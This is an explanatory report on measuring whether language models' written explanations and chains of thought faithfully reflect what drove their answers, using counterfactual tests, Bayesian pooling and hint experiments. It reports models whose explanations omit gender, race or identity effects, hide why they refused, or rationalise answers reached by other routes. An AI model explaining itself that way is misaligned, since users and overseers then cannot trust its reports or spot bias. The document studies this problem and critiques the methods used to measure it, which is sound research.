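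If a model suggests pneumonia and the intervals for the importance of fever and of a shadow on the X-ray overlap, the display should show the clinician that the model used both findings but that it is unclear which mattered more. It should also show her the shadow, so that she can judge it herself, and whether the suggestion would change without either finding. It must also make clear that the intervals describe the model's use of the findings, not the chance that the patient has pneumonia. Otherwise she may read a narrow interval as a confident diagnosis.

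Even if such a display is accurate, it may not improve people's decisions. A hospital or lender could test this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into practice cases and counting how many its staff follow with and without the display.

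## Can a language model's own explanations be tested the same way?

A user can ask a language model to explain its decision in ordinary sentences, without a separate program like LIME to estimate the reasons. A lender could paste in a loan application and get back a recommendation to refuse it, with a paragraph about missed payments. But the model generates that paragraph as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the recommendation. The explanation can be plausible but false, and it has no coefficients for which to calculate uncertainty intervals.

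In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time instead of 26%, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Each explanation was reasonable by itself. The bias showed only when the researchers changed the input and compared the answers, as LIME does.

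### Scoring explanations against answers

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method.

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and sorts them into broad categories.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced and the rest unchanged.
3. The model under test answers the original question and each altered version 50 times.
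4. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect from how far the answers shift.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason. This share is the concept's implied effect.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and the implied effects.

The causal effect in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

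effect = Σ_y P(y | altered) · log[ P(y | altered) / P(y | original) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages the result over them. The effect is zero when altering the concept does not change the probabilities of the answers. In the nursing example, the split between the two candidates goes from 26–74 to 70–30, which gives gender an effect of 0.42, while its implied effect is zero.

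A score of 1 means that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means that they mention concepts with smaller effects more often.

### Pooling the questions

Fifty answers give only a rough percentage. If a model picks an answer half the time, the observed share can easily be 14 points too high or too low. A question also usually has fewer than ten concepts, and a correlation calculated from three or four points is very unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use two Bayesian hierarchical models, which analyze all the questions together so that the estimates for each question also use data from the others.

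The first model estimates how much each alteration changes the log-odds of an answer. This change, β, has the prior

β ~ N(0, σ_K²)

where σ_K is the typical size of the changes for concepts in category K. The data determine σ_K. If altering people's identities shifts the answers to many questions, σ_K is large and the model accepts a large estimate for the next identity concept. If it rarely matters, the model treats a large estimate as probable noise. Suppose the answers to one question suggest a change of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. With σ_K = 1 the pooled estimate is 0.80, and with σ_K = 0.3 it is 0.26. The prior is centred on zero because similar concepts may push different questions in opposite directions.

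The second model estimates the correlations. It rescales both sets of effects to the same spread within each question, which makes the correlation equal to the slope of a straight line through them. Each question x has its own slope, and the slopes share a mean:

β_x ~ N(μ, 1), with μ ~ N(0, 1)

Here β_x is the score for one question and μ is the score for the whole dataset.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Those figures alone give a correlation of about −0.50. The pooled score is −0.34, which is nearer to the model's average, and its 90% credible interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

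### The scores and their intervals

The researchers used 30 questions from a version of BBQ, a social bias test in which the model chooses between two people on weak evidence, and 30 medical licensing questions from MedQA. The table gives each model's score with its 90% interval.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
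| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, scored highest on both. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored even higher on the bias questions, at 0.81. But the intervals overlap heavily. If the errors are independent, there is only about a three in four chance that GPT-3.5 is really more faithful than GPT-4o on the bias questions.

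Nearly all the width of the published intervals also comes from an assumption about how much the questions differ. The second model fixes the standard deviation of their scores around μ in advance at 1, the largest that numbers between −1 and 1 can have. With 30 questions, this setting alone produces an interval of about ±0.30, even if the researchers knew every question's score exactly. The published intervals are about as wide, with ends 0.25 to 0.34 from the estimates and 0.30 away on average. If the scores vary less than the model assumes, the intervals are too wide for the error they describe.

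They also omit other errors. As Matton and colleagues describe it, the second model treats the causal effects from the first as exact, and neither model accounts for GPT-4o's mistakes. In one question, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the races of two people, but it also changed their genders.

The scores did pass one useful check. Five of the bias questions had clear answers, such as who stayed in the car when the text says who stayed in the driver's seat, so their explanations should be faithful. All three models averaged 0.95 on these questions.

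### What the explanations left out

A single score can hide the most important finding. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 on its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth. The score can also be high when no concept had much effect, because it is a correlation, which depends on how the concepts' effects compare with each other and ignores how large they are. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a question about a wheelchair user and a jogger. Its explanations always cited what the two were doing, but changing that had an effect of only 0.03, and no other concept had a larger effect.

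The effects of individual concepts are therefore more informative than the scores. In the bias questions, they revealed two kinds of omission, the first of which hides social bias. In one question, a Black man fidgeted with his pockets and a White woman asked about prices, and GPT-4o had to say who was trying to buy drugs. When the researchers swapped the identities, GPT-4o became at least twice as likely to pick the person asking about prices, now a Black man. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

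The second hides the influence of safety measures. GPT-4o usually declined to answer the drugs question, and chose the person asking about prices only 8% of the time. When the identities were removed, it chose that person 95% of the time. Its explanations did not mention that identity affected the refusal. Matton and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that teaches models to avoid harmful answers. Claude, by contrast, cited the people's identities in 54% of its explanations for this question, although they had almost no effect on its answers.

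On the medical questions, the explanations misrepresented which evidence influenced the answers. One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and never cited her mental status (effect 0.32). Removing the words "alert and oriented" changed its preferred answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. That change may be medically sensible, but a doctor who read the explanations would have looked for an error in how Claude used her vital signs rather than her mental status.

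A mismatch in the medical results does not always mean that the explanation is false. Claude always cited the patient's anorexia, yet removing the mention of it had an effect of only 0.04. A reader could still infer the diagnosis from the rest of the text, including her refusal of meals. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate the effects of correlated concepts and propose altering several at once.

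*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a more serious case of the same problem, using a simpler test. Bolla and colleagues asked six models 150 MedQA questions, deleted each clinical concept that a model had cited, and checked whether its answer changed. It changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

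A more innocent explanation is that a correct diagnosis often rests on several findings, so it should survive the loss of one. An unsure model may also change its answer between runs even when nothing is deleted, and the concepts did pass more often where a model's answers were less consistent. Asking the unaltered question again and subtracting those chance changes would help isolate the effect of deletion. Matton and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing 50 answers to the original question with 50 to the altered one.

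### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text could be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when it produces the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the question, for instance that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In Young's own tests of open-weight reasoning models, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

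Some models' reasoning and visible answers diverge far more often than others'. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 models in which a misleading hint had determined the answer. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A lender that shows its loan officers only the final answer could be withholding reasoning that better reveals what determined it.

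These percentages depend heavily on who or what decides that a text acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The classifiers rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the cases as faithful, and for one model their ratings differed by 30.6 percentage points. With that many cases, a 95% interval for sampling error would extend less than one percentage point either side of each overall figure. That interval leaves out the choice of classifier, which has a much larger effect, as the choice of kernel does in LIME.

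### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so it may omit the hint and still describe the rest correctly. In their main experiments with three small open models, the hint test rated at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. When they replaced those texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60%, which shows that the model had used its written reasoning in those cases.

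They also divided the hint's influence into two parts. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer.

direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model writes after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability starts at 0.10, rises to 0.30 if the researchers add only the hint, and rises to 0.40 if they substitute only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. For all three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's hint differed clearly from zero, so the hint worked partly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

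Their other evidence is weaker. They generated many reasoning texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For the Gemma model and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 texts. But if all questions were alike, a chance of only 13% per text would produce that figure, and a loan officer normally reads one text. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra texts made little difference in the small models.

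*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a model's reasoning: whether it determines the answer, whether it captures everything in the question that affected the answer, and whether changing it changes the answer. Hint tests concern the second property and the three-dots test concerns the third, so their results can differ without either being wrong. The second property matters most for a refused borrower, because American lenders are not allowed to leave out a principal reason, however accurate the other reasons are.

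Comparing the tests with human judgments does not settle the matter either. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked such tests against about 1,300 reasoning texts from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One common test removes reasoning steps and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Its AUROC was 0.349, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation may depend on every step.

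GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the same texts, reached 0.782. It did better on reasoning that led to correct answers (0.830) than on reasoning that led to wrong ones (0.679), where a warning would be most useful. The labels are people's opinions about a text, and people can't see the computation that produced it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that no definitive measure exists and treats the current ones as proxies.

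Researchers with access to a model's internals can test its explanations more directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features. In five small open models, it compared the features active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. It then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When the overlap was above average, an above-average fall was only 8% more likely. Some features that strongly affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning. A lender that rents a commercial model cannot use this method, because it does not have access to the model's internals.

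### What carries over from feature importance

The basic experiment carries over well, since altering a concept and observing the answer is the same operation as perturbing a loan application. The Bayesian treatment of noise suits language models better than it suits the lender's model. BayesLIME counts a repeated query as new evidence, even though the lender's model always returns the same output. A language model normally generates its words partly at random, so its answer can change from run to run and repeating a query does add information.

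Pooling can be used here too, with a similar risk. In BayLIME the analyst supplies the prior, but here it comes from the other questions, so the result depends on which concepts the researchers group together. GPT-4o first sorted the bias concepts into 40 categories. These were too small to be useful, so Matton and colleagues merged them into three, putting wealth, race and gender together under "identity". If race strongly affects a model and wealth doesn't, pooling makes it too easy to mistake chance variation in the wealth results for a real effect.

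Unlike the input columns of a loan model, the concepts in a text don't come in a fixed list. Someone has to decide whether "missed two payments after losing her job" contains one concept or two. If nobody lists an influence, such as the applicant's spelling, the test won't estimate its effect or give an interval for it.

Querying a language model also takes far more computation than querying a random forest, because the language model has to write an explanation each time. Matton and colleagues collected 14,900 answers from each model for the 30 bias questions, or about 500 per question, and 17,200 for the medical ones. A random forest can produce that many outputs almost instantly.

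Researchers must again choose which quantity to estimate. Matton and colleagues change one concept and hold the others fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead lets the change spread through a causal model of the situation, so changing a person's job may also change her income. The two methods can give different effects for the same concept, and both estimates can be correct. Matton and colleagues' measure also has no sign, so it can show that gender mattered but not which gender benefited.

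A lender can avoid several of these problems by testing one stated reason at a time. If a language model recommends refusing an applicant because of two missed payments, the lender can submit her application 50 times as it stands and 50 times with the missed payments removed. If the refusal rate drops from 90% to 20%, the missed payments mattered. If the rate stays at 90%, the lender should find out what else, alone or together with the missed payments, is causing the refusal before sending the explanation.
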